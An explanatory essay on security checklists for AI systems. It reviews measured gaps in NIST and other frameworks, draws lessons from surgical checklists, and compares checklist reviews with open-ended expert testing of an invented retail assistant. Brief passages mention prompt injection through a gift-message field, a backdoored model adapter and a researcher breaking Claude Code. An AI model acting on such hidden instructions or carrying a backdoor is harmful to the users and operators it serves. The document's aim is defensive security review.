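Studies of AI standards mostly count what the documents leave out. For *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) had five researchers read three standards line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a British toolkit on AI and data protection, and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. The researchers identified 136 security concerns, and four industry experts checked the results. By their count, NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed, and the British toolkit leaves 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved.

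The researchers agreed closely, with reliability scores between 0.84 and 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement), so they read the documents in much the same way. The scores don't show whether another team would define a concern the same way, or whether companies using these frameworks suffer more attacks. Madhavan and colleagues also note that the British toolkit and ALTAI weren't designed as security standards. The 80% figure is therefore a good reason for a company not to rely on the toolkit as its only security guide, but a poor basis for judging the toolkit as a guide to data protection.

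A gap percentage is the share of risks on a reference list that a checklist misses, so the list's author has a lot of influence over the result. Suppose a checklist covers 40 of the 50 risks on a list, a gap of 20%. If another author split the ten missing risks into 30 narrower ones, the same checklist would have a gap of 30 out of 70, or 43%. If a third author merged the ten into two broad ones, the gap would be 2 out of 42, or about 5%.

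NIST's framework shows how much this matters in practice.

| Reference list | Result for NIST's framework |
|---|---|
| Concerns that Madhavan and colleagues identified | 69.23% unaddressed |
| The Cloud Security Alliance's 247 controls | 110 (45%) fully missing, with NIST AI 600-1 counted as part of the framework |
| Ten causes of failure in government, from Salahuddin and colleagues | At least three not covered in enough detail |

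The three causes in the last row are that staff use AI tools without approval, that they adopt these tools faster than new rules appear, and that no one is responsible for that use. Salahuddin and colleagues have not yet tested their ten causes with interviews or case studies. None of the three results is a definitive measure of the gap, and a buyer would learn more from the names of the missing risks.

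Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorted 133 reported incidents into his own list of 53 threats and found a place for every one. This full coverage is weak evidence that the list works, because broad headings make it easier to achieve. "Misuse", which covers incidents from prompt injection to deepfakes, took in 61% of the total. Classifying an incident also doesn't show that any control would have prevented it. The paper also describes its data inconsistently. One passage dates the incidents to 2019–2025 and calls unreliable outputs and bias the most common failures, while another dates them to May–November 2025 and puts misuse first.

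*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 incidents for signs of compliance and found no evidence in 77.1% of them of the monitoring after release that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires. The paper acknowledges that missing public documents can mean poor monitoring or poor reporting. Article 72 didn't apply yet when the study appeared in May 2026, so the percentage doesn't measure violations of the law. Because every system in the sample had an incident, the study can't show whether monitored systems have fewer incidents.

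### What happened in surgery

Surgical checklists, unlike AI checklists, have been tested in large studies that measured harm. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported on the World Health Organization's surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world. After the hospitals introduced it, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the province had required hospitals to report their checklist use publicly. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant.

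These two studies aren't enough to determine why their results differed. Teams may have used the list less faithfully in Ontario. The eight hospitals had volunteered and received help with introducing it, whereas a busy team that has to use a list can tick every box without stopping to talk. Ontario also had much lower rates to begin with, so there was less to prevent. Neither study had a control group, so other improvements could have caused some of the fall in the 2009 study. Ontario may also have had a real benefit that was too small to detect, since its results were compatible with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death.

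The surgical percentages don't transfer to software, because a forgotten antibiotic is much the same mistake in every operating theatre and nobody is trying to get around the checklist. The contrast between the two studies still matters to regulators and large buyers, because a supplier required to complete a checklist may benefit much less from it than one that wanted to.

### When a checklist helps

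The evidence suggests that three conditions affect how well checklist reviews work, although nobody seems to have tested them on language model applications. The examples come from the invented assistant.

| | Helps | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| The failure | Somebody already knows about it: the gateway has a published vulnerability | It is new: attackers put malware into the gateway this morning |
| The answer | The reviewer can see it: the adapter is a pickle file | Nobody can verify it: the adapter has no backdoor |
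| The people | The reviewer can stop the launch | The team gets a bonus for the number of ticks |

The second row also shows why more documentation doesn't always help. Automatically generated AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) can score half the available points with little useful content, and a well-made backdoor can pass every available test.

Checklists can reward the wrong behavior in ways their writers didn't foresee. Stevens and colleagues found two audit checks in the card standard that apply only to companies with a particular safeguard, such as automated monitoring, so a company without the safeguard can't fail the check. Their grid expert said that power companies can be fined for looking for extra weaknesses and reporting what they find. In Rahaman and colleagues' scan of the card shop, one service raised a false alarm, and the researchers had to change harmless code to get the certificate.

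The law can also reward companies for following a checklist. Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software UnStandards*, describes a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they have appropriate controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. This gives companies a good reason to adopt the controls, but less reason to look for problems the controls don't cover.

The retailer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its checklist has four items about the refund log, and a team marks them "not applicable" if it has no log. A team with a poor log could then raise its score by deleting the log. The checklist therefore needs an item that requires the log to exist.

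### Checklists and open-ended testing

Under the right conditions, a checklist catches omissions, the mistakes people are worst at noticing in their own work. An engineer who has spent a month on the refund tool, for example, may forget that the fallback has a contract. A checklist also makes reviews easier to compare if its items have clear pass conditions. Huang and colleagues warn that without them, assessors may interpret the same evidence differently.

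A checklist can also be quick to complete. At half an hour each, the retailer's 50 items would take 25 hours the first time, and much less when repeated after a small change. Long standards can take much more work. One organisation that worked with Stevens and colleagues had a tenth of its staff on compliance alone, and New York's cyber defence office spent about four months preparing for one audit of its tax records.

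The alternative to using a checklist is to hire an expert to look for problems without one. There seems to be no direct comparison of the two for language model applications. Studies of AI programs that search code for vulnerabilities offer a distant analogy. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that the programs detect more vulnerabilities, and raise fewer irrelevant warnings, when the user names a specific kind. When researchers gave a model a longer list of vulnerabilities to look for in *LLMpatronous* (2025), it found flaws that weren't on the first list, but it also raised more false alarms and still missed some flaws. Human reviewers may face a similar trade-off, though these studies don't show it.

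The next table gives a judgement about what each approach would probably find in the invented assistant.

| Problem | Reviewer with the checklist | Expert free to look anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| The adapter is a pickle file | Finds it in minutes | Finds it if the test includes the files |
| The fallback's contract allows training on order details | Finds it | Probably never opens the contract |
| The publisher has stopped maintaining the main model | Finds it | Unlikely to ask |
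| A customer can hide instructions in an order's gift message | Misses it unless an item mentions gift messages | Likely to find it |
| Two tools are safe alone but leak an address together | Misses it if the items cover each tool separately | May find it |
| The adapter has a backdoor with a secret trigger | Misses it | Almost certainly misses it |

Experts find new combinations because they can follow up any clue. One researcher broke Claude Code this way after 720 scripted attacks had failed. But the result depends on who does the work. Stevens's six researchers averaged 14 years of security experience, yet the grid expert pointed out a weakness they had missed. Smaller power producers face fewer requirements, so an attacker can use public information to identify the least protected ones.

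If the retailer can afford both reviews, it should keep them separate at first, because the overlap gives a rough idea of how many problems both missed. Suppose the checklist reviewer finds 12 problems, the expert finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The expert has found a third of the checklist reviewer's problems. If the expert also found a third of all the problems, there are about 30 in total. The two reviews together found 18, which leaves about 12.

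This estimate assumes that the reviews are independent and that every problem is equally easy to find. It will be too low if both reviews mostly find the easy problems, and too high if they look in quite different places, because the overlap will then be small. The estimate also can't include a backdoor that neither review could detect. Even so, an overlap of one problem out of 20 should worry the retailer much more than an overlap of nine out of ten.

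With a smaller budget, it makes sense to fix the checklist failures first, so that the expert's paid time doesn't go to problems the checklist already found, such as the pickle file. The retailer can then turn each of the expert's findings into a new checklist item. The project in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* did something similar. After each confirmed problem, an AI agent fixed it, looked for similar ones elsewhere and recorded any lesson for later. The accumulated checks eventually covered many of the concerns in established lists, including one from OWASP, although the paper doesn't claim that this made the software secure. For the gift message, the new item should cover every field that a customer can edit and the assistant later reads, because an attacker who finds the gift message blocked will probably try the delivery instructions next.
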